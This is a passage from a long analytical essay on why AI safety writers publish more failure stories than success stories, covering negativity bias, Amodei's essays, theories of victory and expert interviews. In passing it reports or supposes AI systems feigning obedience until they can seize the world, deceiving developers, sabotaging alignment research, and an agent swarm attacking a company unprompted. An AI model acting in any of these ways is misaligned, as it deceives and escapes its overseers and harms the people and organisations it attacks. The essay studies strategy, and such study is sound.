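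Sharing may matter more than clicking, because it determines which texts a whole community sees. Robertson and colleagues say their effects were noticeably smaller than those in research on sharing, and *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports that people also favour negative articles when they post links. If each person who passes on an article slightly favours negative ones, the advantage of negative articles could grow as they spread.

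Votes on LessWrong also favour posts about failure. But voters there have often read several thousand words by an author they know, so voting is a very different decision from clicking on a headline. They may also have been unusually worried to begin with.

### Why a sensitive alarm can be rational

Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, explains why a system that protects against danger should give many false alarms. Suppose that an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away costs 100 calories, and an attack would cost 10,000. If running gives complete protection, the animal should run whenever

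probability of a lion > cost of running ÷ cost of an attack = 100 ÷ 10,000 = 1%

If the chance of a lion is exactly 1%, 99 out of 100 escapes are unnecessary. But 100 escapes burn 10,000 calories, the same as the animal would lose in the one attack they prevent, so it loses nothing by running every time. If the noise indicates a 5% chance of a lion, the animal loses an average of 500 calories by staying put and only 100 by running, so running is clearly better.

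Baumeister and colleagues explain negativity bias itself in much the same way. Someone who misses an opportunity may regret it, but someone who ignores a danger even once may die, so evolution favoured people who paid more attention to danger. The bias and the fair response therefore overlap, since a negativity bias may be a rough version of Nesse's rule that suited the dangers our ancestors faced. Whether it suits AI depends on how much harm would actually come from ignoring a danger compared with missing an opportunity.

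The philosopher Hans Jonas defended a similar priority in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979. His rule was that when people can't predict a powerful technology's long-term effects, they should give a bad forecast more weight than a good one. Evolution proceeds by small steps and can recover from mistakes, but technology makes large changes quickly, and people may lose the ability to reverse them. He thought nobody had the right to risk humanity's existence in order to improve its condition. Jonas meant his rule for cases where people can't calculate a probability, whereas Nesse's requires at least a rough one.

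Jonas also argued that people have a duty to imagine distant disasters, because they discover what they value by seeing it threatened. This is perhaps the strongest philosophical defence of failure stories, since it means people can learn from them what is worth protecting as well as what might go wrong.

But caution has downsides too, and the greater they are, the higher Nesse's threshold. It rises further if the response gives only partial protection. If running prevented only half of lion attacks, the animal should run only once the chance of a lion reached 2%.

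The same calculation for AI depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose that advanced AI would save a million lives a year, so that a ten-year delay would cost ten million. If the delay were certain to prevent human extinction, it would be worth that cost whenever the risk exceeded

10 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.125%

counting only people alive today. If the delay removed just a tenth of the risk, the threshold would be 1.25%. If AI would save 30 million lives a year, about half of all deaths, it would be 37.5%. Counting future generations would bring all these figures down a great deal. So two people can agree that extinction is far worse than delay and still disagree about whether to delay.

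Jonas's rule is also hard to apply when every option has a bad forecast. Someone who opposes delay can say that people will die of diseases AI might have cured, or that a more reckless country will build the technology first. Jonas would allow enormous risks to avert a supreme evil, but not to make life better. He would probably have put curing ordinary diseases in the second category, but the threat of a hostile power with superintelligence is harder to dismiss.

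The objection that unnecessary caution does harm is much weaker against writing than against policy. An unnecessary failure story usually wastes a few hours of the writer's and readers' time, while an unnecessary ten-year delay could lead to millions of deaths. High stakes can therefore justify many failure stories without justifying every measure proposed in them. High stakes also don't make the stories more likely to be true. An animal is right to run from a noise that has a 1% chance of being a lion, even though there is probably no lion.

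High stakes explain part of the imbalance better than the rest. They are a good reason to write about avoiding catastrophe before describing a good world afterwards. They aren't a reason to neglect success stories, because these are about how people avoid the catastrophe, and a writer worried about extinction should want to understand that as much as what causes it.

### The reply of Yudkowsky and Soares

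Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the charge of pessimism in *Are you just pessimistic?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say they are much more optimistic than the average person about nuclear power, genetic engineering, nanotechnology and many other technologies, and somewhat less worried than most people about nuclear war and the worst climate scenarios. They expect a wonderful future if humanity survives. They worry more about superintelligence because other technologies don't think for themselves or plot ways to escape.

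This is good evidence that they are not gloomy by temperament, although it rests on their own description of themselves. A generally fearful person would hardly be so keen on nuclear power. Carlsmith found the retreat from nuclear power encouraging, but an enthusiast for the technology might call it an expensive false alarm. The same evidence is weaker against negativity bias, which psychologists think nearly everyone has, including cheerful people. Someone can also be fair about most subjects but biased about the one they have staked their reputation on.

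Yudkowsky and Soares argue against judging how likely a future is by counting the stories that lead to it. They imagine someone predicting that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all purple. A clever writer could invent hundreds of ways for that to happen, but it would still be very unlikely because it is so specific. They think a good outcome from superintelligence is similarly specific, because developers have little control over what a superintelligence will aim for.

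They are right about counting, and the point applies to pessimists too, since the larger number of failure posts on LessWrong is no evidence that AI is dangerous. The whale comparison is less convincing, because nobody is trying to produce eight purple whales, whereas thousands of people are trying to make AI safe. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that a narrow outcome can happen if the dominant forces in the world are steering towards it. So the disagreement is about whether developers can steer AI towards a safe outcome, and facts about people's temperaments won't settle it.

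Their policy depends less on their pessimism than one might expect. In a footnote, they say that someone who puts the odds at "maybe fifty-fifty" already has more than enough reason to support an aggressive international response. This is the same argument as Nesse's, which holds even at a much lower probability.

### How to tell a bias from a priority

A failure story written out of bias can still be true, just as an anxious person who checks the stove every night may one day find it on. If writers would publish failure stories however safe AI was, the number of stories is not evidence of how dangerous it is, but readers can still check each story's claims. For example, they can judge the claim that training produces systems that seek power by looking at evidence about training, whatever the writer's motives.

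The origin of the stories does matter to readers who can't check the claims and must rely on the writers' judgement. Several observations could help them decide how far to trust that judgement.

| Observation | Expected from a bias | Expected from a justified priority |
|---|---|---|
| Writers' past forecasts | Bad events happened less often than they predicted, and good events more often | Their probabilities were about right for both |
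| Evidence that a particular danger has shrunk | They go on writing about it as before | They write less about it and move to larger dangers |
| Equally well-supported success and failure stories | They study and share the failure story more | They show similar interest in both |
| Subjects where little is at stake | They still concentrate on what could go wrong | They give benefits and harms similar attention |

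Nobody appears to have made these comparisons systematically for AI safety writers, but a few individual cases are suggestive. Christiano's scenarios were much bleaker than his own forecast, and Barak wrote about how AI might go badly only months after reporting good news about alignment. Both seem to focus on failure because they consider it a priority, rather than because of a negativity bias. Yudkowsky and Soares are enthusiastic about other technologies, which is also evidence that they don't dwell on the dangers of everything new.

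The accuracy of past forecasts would be the most useful evidence, but forecasts of extinction can't be used because nobody would survive to score a correct one. Researchers would have to use smaller predictions, such as when a model will first deceive its developers in a given way or whether a safety method will still work on the next generation of models. They would need many hopeful predictions as well as worrying ones, but writers who rarely describe success may have made few hopeful ones.

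Researchers could test for a negativity bias by writing two summaries of the same safety study, one in which the method worked and one in which it failed, and giving each AI safety writer one at random. They could then ask how good the study was, how likely its result was to be correct, and whether the writer would share it. A writer who was more willing to share the failure could reasonably argue that false reassurance does more harm than a false alarm. It would be much harder to defend rating the study as better, or its result as more likely to be correct, just because the method failed, unless the writer already had good reason to expect it to fail.

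## Which habits and incentives in the field discourage success stories?

According to *Positive Visions for AI* (2024), by the bloggers Rudolf and Florence, the AI safety movement grew out of a mailing list called SL4, where Yudkowsky and others discussed, and hoped for, an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) and the colonisation of the universe. The visions have since become less ambitious, even though AI has come much closer. Rudolf and Florence give three causes. People who think extinction is likely concentrate on preventing it. People who work on policy avoid talking about radical benefits because they don't want to look weird. And recent progress has drawn researchers towards concrete problems in machine learning.

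Rudolf and Florence tell a similar story about the companies. DeepMind set out to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, but it is now part of Alphabet's "corporate machinery", and OpenAI increasingly focuses on profit and products. Accelerationists are now the enthusiasts, but Rudolf and Florence complain that their visions seem to stop at successful start-ups.

This history is plausible, but Rudolf and Florence give it only a few sentences and cite no early texts. They were also introducing their own positive vision, so they had a reason to say that others had neglected the subject. And on their account, the movement mostly lost positive visions, such as colonising the universe, which don't explain how anyone survives the intelligence explosion. The habits they describe could still discourage success stories, and so could several others.

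### Who joins and who leaves

People who expect AI to kill everyone have a stronger reason to work on AI safety than people who expect it to go well. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 machine-learning graduates are very worried about AI. If 10% of them and 1% of the others go into AI safety, the field gains 20 very worried people and 8 others. About 71% of the newcomers are then very worried, compared with 20% of all the graduates, even though nobody has changed their mind or discouraged anyone.

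People can also leave the field when they become more hopeful. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. He thinks current strategies will be enough. In a LessWrong comment, he told Anthropic's researchers to carry on, since they were a good part of the reason alignment was on track, but suggested that everyone else do something different. If other optimists take his advice, the people who remain in the field will be more pessimistic on average.

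People who become more hopeful don't always leave the field, though. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Transformer points out that even 5% could make AI the biggest threat humanity faces, so he still has good reason to stay.

The movement's early history also suggests that selection isn't the whole explanation. If Rudolf and Florence are right, its first members were enthusiasts who became worried after they joined. Amodei went into AI in 2014 hoping to speed up medical research, and by 2016 he was working on AI's risks. A survey of what researchers expected when they joined and what they expect now would be much better evidence than a few careers.

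It also isn't obvious that a field full of worried people would write fewer success stories, since they have more reason than anyone to look for a way out. Someone relaxed about AI may see few dangers to avoid, and so have little to put in a success story, while someone like Soares finds most success stories unbelievable. The people most likely to write them take the dangers seriously but think we can avoid them. Selection would leave the field with fewer of these people if they never joined, or if they left as soon as they became more hopeful.

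### Science fiction and advertising

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei says people sometimes take him for a pessimist because he talks so much about AI's risks, but he thinks those risks are the only thing standing between us and a fundamentally positive future. He gives four reasons for having written so little about the benefits. First, market forces will produce many of them anyway, whereas people's actions can greatly change the risks. Second, a company that praises AI sounds like a propagandist, or as if it wants to distract people from the downsides. Third, he dislikes public figures who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. Fourth, people who discuss radical futures tend to bring in uploaded minds and space exploration, which makes the subject seem unreal and puts most readers off.

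The reason about market forces is unrelated to how he sounds. It justifies neglecting positive visions but not success stories, because someone who wants to change the risks needs to know how people might escape them.

The other three are mostly about reputation. The worry about propaganda applies mainly to companies, since academics with no product to sell have much less to fear, and many AI executives have promised utopia anyway. The worry about science fiction is more general, and it matches what Rudolf and Florence say about people in policy. But it applies to failure stories too, since a machine that feigns obedience until it can seize the world sounds at least as much like science fiction as a treaty with inspectors does. Amodei later complained that some of the loudest people warning about AI in 2023 and 2024 used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction.

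Writing about risk can also draw suspicion of propaganda. When Amodei called for slower AI progress in September 2026, Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, one reading of his essay was that it was a marketing ploy before a stock market listing. Fear of being accused of propaganda probably keeps some people from describing utopias, but it doesn't explain very well why people choose failure stories over success stories.

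A writer who worries about AI but publishes a hopeful essay may also have to prove afterwards that the worry is sincere, a drawback Amodei didn't list. On LessWrong, one reader of *Machines of Loving Grace* asked for the most direct things he had published about extinction, and noted that OpenAI had mentioned it more plainly. Others pointed to his 2023 written testimony to Congress and his signature on a public statement about extinction risk. One commenter explained that the essay deliberately assumes aligned AI and so leaves misalignment out.

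### Amodei's later essays

In the same essay, Amodei predicted that he would go on talking mostly about risks, and he has. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, a sequel to *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses appearing around 2027. It might have hostile goals, or be used by terrorists or a dictator. Even a peaceful one might cause mass unemployment, and the speed of change might itself be destabilising. He remarks that accelerationists and safety advocates had both, oddly, failed to give people something inspiring to fight for.

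By the middle of the year he was writing about governments. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to slow down. He says two things convinced him. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

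He says he shifted his focus towards risk because of what AI systems did, rather than because of the culture around him. Readers may doubt this, since he runs a company with a large commercial interest in how governments regulate AI.

But as he wrote more about risk, he also wrote more of a success story. *Machines of Loving Grace* assumes that everything goes right and skips the transition. *The Adolescence of Technology* adds thoughts on how to address each of its five risks. *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes three steps: independent evaluators inside AI companies, limits on the pace of progress across democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, outlines legislation that includes speed limits on AI that improves itself. In it he still says that with the right choices we can make the risks "very small".

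Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, commends him for publishing but doubts that his plan would achieve this. Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, thinks that making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary too. Here two people who worry about AI disagree about the steps to a good outcome, which is the kind of discussion Krieger couldn't find.

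### Fear of feeding a race

Some people may say little about AI's benefits because they fear that others will hurry to get them. A government that expects superintelligence to cure cancer has more reason to want it first, and companies in a race have less time for safety. Rudolf and Florence mention people who think even alignment research should stay unpublished because it might speed up the creation of unaligned AI. Anyone that cautious would presumably hesitate to publish an enthusiastic account of AI's benefits. This is an inference, since Rudolf and Florence don't name anyone who withheld a success story for fear of a race.

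Warnings can also encourage a race to build AI. Rudolf and Florence say that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, credits Yudkowsky with getting him interested in AI. A failure story presents AI as enormously powerful, and some readers will conclude that they should build it themselves.

The rewards of winning the AI race are already well known, so success stories hardly need to advertise them. According to Alberto, Donald Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" when he rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown. The fear of advertising these rewards makes little sense for a success story like *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence, though it makes more sense for a text that promises wealth and power to whoever gets there first.

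### The scenario five writers left out

The clearest case of self-censorship comes from the five people who sketched six success scenarios in 2022. One of them commented under the post that they had considered including another scenario but feared it might harm the reputation of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has many members in AI safety. They left it out even though other people had already discussed it publicly.

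A commenter took the missing scenario to involve a "pivotal act", a decisive step that stops anybody else from building dangerous AI. Wei Dai's Pivotal Tool is a system for carrying one out. A movement known for charity understandably wouldn't want to be associated with a plan to shut down everyone else's AI projects. The commenter didn't object to leaving out the frightening versions, but thought it tragic that people so rarely discussed very different kinds of pivotal act. If the commenter is right, embarrassment about the worst plans has also reduced discussion of more acceptable ones.

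The writers' admission is good evidence that this happens, but weak evidence that it happens a lot. They considered at least seven scenarios and published six.

Success stories are probably more likely than failure stories to cause offence, because they say who should act and who has to give something up. Amodei's plan required cooperation from Washington and Beijing. Alberto reports that Trump refused and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese newspaper, described the plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development. *AI 2027* could avoid some offence by inventing a company called OpenBrain, but a treaty proposal has to name the countries involved.

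### The habit of attacking proposals

Computer security engineers assume that an intelligent attacker will look for the weakest point in a system, so they distrust a design until it has survived serious attempts to break it. AI safety researchers call this attitude "security mindset" and have good reason to adopt it, since a capable AI system could be such an attacker. But it makes success stories hard to write, because a critic can reject one over any single flaw the writer hasn't fixed.

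Karnofsky evidently expected criticism when he published his story of avoiding catastrophe by luck. He warned readers that it "won't have security mindset, to say the least", and that he and others could easily name ways it could fail. He published it anyway because he thought an end-to-end picture would help people understand his view and argue with it.

Writers can also discourage themselves by looking for what could go wrong in a hopeful story before anyone else sees it. In *Envision paradise in the face of catastrophe*, Wehner (2025) recalls reading about positive futures for a course on AGI strategy. He first thought of everything that could go wrong and wondered whether people should just focus on avoiding doom. He later found this attitude "dull and uninspired" and wrote a post urging other worried people to imagine good futures. Another writer with the same first reaction might never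 have written one.

### How readers treated hopeful writing

AI safety readers don't seem to dislike optimism, judging by the reception of one hopeful piece. In late 2025 Garriga-Alonso published *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, arguing that developers are basically succeeding at making AI systems do what people intend. He said he wasn't fully convinced and invited readers to attack his weak points. A reader called Simon replied with a long critical comment, and the two then recorded a debate, *Will we get alignment by default*. Simon argued that we may get only one chance to align superintelligence and that current methods are too weak. Listeners seem to have enjoyed the debate, although one doubted that anyone would settle the question before somebody built dangerous AI.

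In 2026, the researchers quoted by Transformer took the good news seriously but disagreed with Garriga-Alonso about how far the evidence extends. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agrees that developers can improve their safeguards gradually as models improve, but says they are still working "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, says that basic methods for overseeing smarter systems have worked better than he expected, but that a lot will break down once models are far beyond human ability. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long worked on AI risk, thinks that safe AI is possible only with regulation.

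A long LessWrong post from early 2026 about the difficulty of alignment was received more warmly. The post estimates that people have put between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years into AI safety. Making steam engines safe took about 15,000 to 30,000, and rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme took around three and a half million. The writer guesses that alignment is 10% done, or perhaps 20% excluding the more routine work. One commenter called the post "a remarkable work of scholarship". Another agreed with most of it but objected that a year of research achieves much more today than it did in the nineteenth century. The writer replied that these were good points and that the 10% guess already allowed for them.

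These comments are weaker evidence than they seem that optimism is welcome, because the post isn't very optimistic. The field grows by about 20% a year, so in five years the total work done will be about two and a half times what it is now. That would take alignment from 10% done to 25%. The writer hopes AGI is at least five years away, but thinks researchers very likely won't finish the work in time.

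The writer also explained in a long footnote that the post was not an attack on Yudkowsky and that nobody should use it against him. Some of this is ordinary kindness towards a man who gets a lot of abuse, but it also suggests that the writer found it socially risky to say that some of the field's old fears no longer applied.

Some hopeful posts get very little attention. Wehner's had 20 points and friendly comments from two people, which may be more discouraging than an argument. By contrast, commenters were delighted with *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, and one described it as among the best things they had read on alignment research in recent years. That post is a critique of Yudkowsky's pessimism, so perhaps a field in the habit of criticism rewards optimists who find faults in failure stories more than those who write success stories.

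This evidence suggests that readers are willing to hear good news and to argue about it. Fear of criticism may still deter writers, because those who gave up left no posts to comment on. The sample is also very small. Researchers could do better by comparing votes and comments on a random selection of hopeful and gloomy posts by equally well-known authors, and by asking people what they decided not to publish.

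### In defence of strict criticism

The best argument for strict criticism is that a government or company might act on a bad plan. Critics have found real faults in proposals such as the Pivotal Tool and training on human feedback. Ruling out an approach can also be progress. Mathematicians haven't solved P versus NP, the problem of whether answers that are easy to check are always easy to find, but they have shown that three approaches won't work.

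This defence relies on selected examples as much as the complaint does. We can point to bad plans that critics exposed, but we can't list the good ones that they wrongly rejected or that nobody dared to publish. So we know that criticism has been useful, but not whether the field has the right amount of it.

The right amount of criticism depends partly on what kind of problem alignment is. In cryptography, a single flaw can expose everything, so it makes sense to throw out a flawed design. The LessWrong writer who made the steam engine comparison expects AI safety to be more like air or nuclear safety, where engineers add precautions in layers and fix the flaws they find. If so, a flaw in one layer is a reason to add another, and a flawed success story may still be worth keeping.

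Garriga-Alonso makes a similar point about bridges. When one falls, engineers use what they learn to build the next. He thinks people can fail at alignment many times and still be fine, because progress is smooth and expensive enough that no new model will suddenly be able to overpower everyone. If Simon is right that there is only one chance, people won't get to learn from a failure, so a plan has to withstand harsh criticism before anyone tries it.

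Critics can find fault with a plan without discarding it. Lifland is strict with Amodei, but he also identifies what is missing, an international agreement. If China refused one, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China, and try to slow China down in the meantime.

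## Does research lose direction without success stories?

Lifland could say what was missing from Amodei's plan because Amodei had published one. Convergence Analysis, a research group, wants others in AI governance to do the same. In *AI governance needs a theory of victory* (2024), the group criticizes the field for often treating its job as preventing several disasters, each with its own threat model. It thinks people would plan better if they first described the secure state they hope to reach.

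Its first main reason is that one outcome is easier to plan for than many separate dangers. The second is that groups that never state their aims may undermine one another, either because a measure against one threat makes another worse or because they are unknowingly working towards incompatible end states.

Convergence Analysis uses chess to explain the first reason. Beginners often lose to well-known opening traps. They could memorise a defence to each trap, but many find it easier to learn an opening system such as the London, an arrangement of pieces they can set up without thinking much about the opponent's replies.

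The analogy makes the argument look a little stronger than it is. Generations of chess players have tested the London System, but nobody has tested a theory of victory for AI. London players also still have to learn about threats. For example, White brings out a bishop early, which leaves a pawn undefended, and Black often attacks it with the queen. Still, a player with a system knows what to do when nothing is under attack, unlike one who has only memorised traps. This kind of guidance seems to be the real advantage of having a success story.

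Karnofsky's complaint that realistic best-case visions were largely missing prompted the six scenarios of 2022. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* still describes much less work on theories of victory than on threat models. The two attempts it covers to classify theories of victory are those six scenarios and a list of five categories that largely overlaps with them. In *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, Ammann introduces her own story by remarking that there aren't many detailed ones.

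There are plenty of outlines of success, but few accounts detailed enough to follow. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, compares nine outlines, and *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* covers 15. BlueDot also has a course unit on the subject, *The Proposal Landscape*, with a section called "Visions of Victory".

### What a theory of victory has to include

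Convergence Analysis calls the secure end state an "endgame", which should keep the risk from AI negligible for a very long time and leave people free to decide what to do next. A permanent dictatorship with perfectly controlled AI might meet the first requirement but not the second.

The strategy for reaching the endgame should be plausible and specific enough for somebody to act on. Persuading every AI company to stop immediately and voluntarily isn't plausible. An unforeseen technical barrier that halts progress indefinitely might save everyone, but nobody can act on it.

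Convergence Analysis suggests an expected time to failure of several hundred or thousands of years as an example of negligible risk. At constant risk, an expected wait of 500 years means a 0.2% chance of failure each year, or about 18% over a century, so the lower end of this range is a weaker standard than it sounds. In its scenario planning work, Convergence Analysis instead asks for a risk that keeps falling.

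Convergence Analysis requires a theory of victory to tell somebody what to do, which excludes Karnofsky's story of avoiding catastrophe by luck. He had earlier written two success stories, one in which powerful AI arrives gradually and one in which it arrives suddenly. Both rely on a leading AI company and a standards organisation making many good choices. His *Success without dignity* argues that the world has a real chance of avoiding catastrophe even if the communities working on existential risk from misaligned AI hardly grow. Convergence Analysis is right to exclude this story, because nobody can adopt luck as a plan. But if Karnofsky is right, a lack of theories of victory does less damage than one might fear, because the world may avoid catastrophe without following one.

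A theory of victory should also work in every plausible scenario, which is the hardest requirement to meet. Convergence Analysis describes a study of European competition law in which Hua and Belfield used five features of the future, such as how fast AI develops and how many actors are in the lead, and got 486 combinations. Kilian and colleagues used 14 features and got 15,116,544 combinations.

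Convergence Analysis concedes that a robust theory is probably a set of conditional plans, with different endgames for different scenarios. That is less simple than the organization promised. Planning for one outcome may be easier than planning to avoid ten, but planning for a different outcome in each scenario may not be.

### How one story sets priorities

In the podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky described a success story that does guide action. Once AI systems are about as capable as people, developers set huge numbers of them to work on alignment. In a few months, these systems might do the equivalent of thousands of years of human research. They also find ways to show which systems are dangerous and to persuade people to stop them. Eventually safe systems outnumber dangerous ones, much as law-abiding people outnumber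 criminals today. Karnofsky said this could work, though in some ways he hated the idea because it puts off the problem until everything is moving very fast.

The story depends on the early systems being unable or unwilling to sabotage the research. It also depends on who has them first, and on whether that developer uses them for safety or to build the next model sooner. Someone with this story in mind would plausibly arrive at Karnofsky's four priorities: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful and careful AI company, and information security. Security matters as much as alignment here because a thief who copied the first such system could use it for something else. Someone who started only from the threat of misaligned AI might have left security out.

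Karnofsky's story also shows how a preference can influence, or at least appear to influence, which story someone tells. His wife is the president of Anthropic, as he reminds listeners, and that is a reason to be especially cautious about his case for a careful AI company.

### One intervention under three theories

Convergence Analysis discusses three candidates for a theory of victory. Under a moratorium, countries agree to indefinitely prevent AI development beyond some threshold. Under an "AI leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency that uses one, prevents everyone else from building dangerous AI. Under defensive acceleration, an idea associated with Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin, governments and developers favour protective technologies so that defence stays ahead of attack.

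All three have serious difficulties. A moratorium requires unprecedented cooperation from countries that would each gain from cheating. A leviathan could make a mistake permanent, and if people can overrule it, malicious people can also capture it. Defensive acceleration runs against the incentives of private companies, and people often can't tell in advance whether a technology will mainly help attackers or defenders. Convergence Analysis thinks defensive acceleration may work better alongside a moratorium than alone.

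But its comparison of a leviathan with a moratorium contains a mistake. It says a leviathan isn't worth building if the first such AI is more likely to have problematic goals than a moratorium is to succeed without it. If these chances were 30% and 20%, people following this rule would reject the leviathan, although it would work 70% of the time and the moratorium only 20%. The right comparison is between the chance of problematic goals and the chance that the moratorium *fails*, though this still leaves out how bad each failure would be.

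Limits on how much computing power developers may use to train a model would be useful under all three theories, but each theory would require different limits. Convergence Analysis discusses controlling computing power only under the moratorium, so the other two rows of this table are inferences.

| Theory of victory | Who must obey the limit | How long it lasts | What would defeat its purpose |
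|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Everyone, including governments and armies | Indefinitely | An exemption for anybody |
| AI leviathan | Everyone except the project building the leviathan | Until the leviathan can enforce its own rules | A limit with no exemption |
| Defensive acceleration | Developers whose work mainly helps attackers | Until defences are ready | A limit that slows defence as much as attack |

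For a moratorium, the limit is most of the plan. Yudkowsky, whose proposal Convergence Analysis quotes, wants the ceiling to fall over time because better algorithms need less computing power. If improvements halved the requirement every year, then after ten years developers could reach the same capability with

1 ÷ 2^10 ≈ 0.001

or about a thousandth of the original computing power. The ceiling would have to fall just as far, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller groups of chips.

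For a leviathan, the limit is temporary and holds everyone else back while one project finishes its work. Yudkowsky says China must see that America isn't seeking an advantage, but exempting one project would give somebody an advantage. People who want a moratorium and people who want a leviathan could therefore campaign together for "limits on computing power" and then disagree as soon as somebody drafted the law.

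Under defensive acceleration, the effect of a limit depends on timing. Suppose that in two years attackers will have an AI system for finding software flaws, but defenders will need three years to finish repairing important software, leaving the world exposed for a year. A limit that delays both sides by a year does not change that gap. If defenders can do the repairs with existing models, the same limit delays only the attackers and closes the gap.

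The value of a limit also depends on how hard alignment is. Convergence Analysis points out in its work on scenarios that if alignment is easy, people might prefer to have powerful AI sooner. A limit would then mostly delay the benefits.

Some measures are useful whichever theory turns out to be right. An international register of large chip clusters would help inspectors enforce a moratorium, help a leading project watch its rivals and help governments find dangerous developers. Delaney and colleagues say that better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable under almost all of their nine visions. A larger American lead over China looks less valuable in visions that try to preserve a balance of power. When no theory is clearly best, Convergence Analysis recommends looking for broadly useful measures, such as public awareness and stronger governance organisations. If few such measures exist,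 it suggests committing to one theory or to a group of compatible theories.

This advice partly answers the complaint that research has no direction. Someone who can't choose between the three theories still has good reason to work on chip registers and cybersecurity, but they could only find that out by comparing the theories.

### What 17 safety experts said success would take

*Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR AI, reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts held between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked them to imagine a world in which AI would have caused an existential catastrophe but the AI safety community prevented it, and to describe what the community had done.

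| Answer | People who gave it |
|---|---|
| Developed technical solutions, such as thorough safety tests | 8 |
| Helped pass regulation | 7 |
| Spread a safety mindset and safety tools among AI developers | 6 |
| Improved society's understanding of AI | 4 |
| Slowed AI development | 3 |

One person could give several answers, and the figures are minimums because not every topic came up in every interview. The sample wasn't representative, since everyone in it took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously and nobody from MIRI was available. The interviews took place when GPT-4 was the standard of comparison, so some interviewees have probably changed their minds.

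Most of the reported answers are activities, such as testing and regulating, rather than accounts of how the world becomes secure. One person came closer to an endgame, suggesting that if the first five or so very capable systems are aligned well enough, they might prevent a sixth, unaligned one from seizing power. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, was sceptical.

Many of the 17 interviewees were vague about failure too. The interviewer often had to push them for anything concrete, and sometimes asked only for a plausible-sounding vignette. So a person can work on AI safety without a detailed story of success or failure.

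The interviewees disagreed about some basic matters. Two were unenthusiastic about regulation. Three favoured slowing development, but three named campaigning for a pause when asked about the field's mistakes. Nora Belrose wanted faster development of open-source AI so that everyone could have their own system, while another considered misuse of open-source models the main existential threat.

Belrose had a clear idea of success, though she would otherwise be a good example of the strategic incoherence that worries Convergence Analysis. She put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1% and the chance of extreme, permanent inequality at about 5%, and she wanted a future that avoids the more likely danger. Someone with the opposite estimates would reasonably want tighter control of powerful models. If both published a theory of victory, they would understand their disagreement better but still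 undermine each other's work.

Ideas of success also affect what researchers study. Six people named mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's internal workings, as the most promising research direction, though two others disagreed. Four were excited about testing models by their outward behaviour. Ajeya Cotra thought behavioural tests might provide up to 85% of what people need. Many hoped interpretability would provide 100%, but this would require breakthroughs, and there may not be time for them. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, thought interpretability was the only way to rule out deception completely.

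Whether catching 85% of bad systems is enough depends on the success story. In a world with many safeguards, like the second of the six scenarios from 2022, a test that misses some bad systems is very useful. If a single deceptive system could take over the world, missing 15% might be fatal. Researchers who never say which world they are preparing for can't really settle how much to spend on each method.

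People may also share a technical goal but want it for different reasons. *Four visions of Transformative AI success* describes a camp that wants "helper AIs", which do specifically what people ask. Some in this camp see helper AIs as the long-term future, but more often people see them as a safe way to reach something else. The two groups could work on the same project for years, but they would disagree about what to do when it succeeded.

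### Can research do without a destination?

A few of the people FAR AI interviewed disagreed with the project itself, because they thought people in AI safety typically spend too much time on theories of impact. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gave the fullest argument for this view. When the interviewer asked how better science would prevent catastrophe, he said he could make up answers but mostly tried not to. He said understanding helps in ways that people can't predict before they have it. He described the history of science as plans failing and people making discoveries by accident.

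Cotra compared the situation to cars driving through fog in a landscape with spikes, piles of gold and a cliff at the end. Clearing the fog lets the cars go faster towards the gold, but she would still clear it if they were otherwise heading for the spikes. The drivers can know that seeing further is an improvement without having a map of the destination.

Research can also advance by removing known faults. Researchers can work on a model that deceives its users, or that anyone can talk into helping with an attack, without agreeing on what the world should look like in 2100. Karnofsky makes a related point in a later interview. According to Wiblin, who conducted it, Karnofsky thinks a company can get large safety benefits at very little cost if it chooses its measures well, and that other companies will then adopt them. These partial gains are worthwhile even if some developers never adopt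 the measures.

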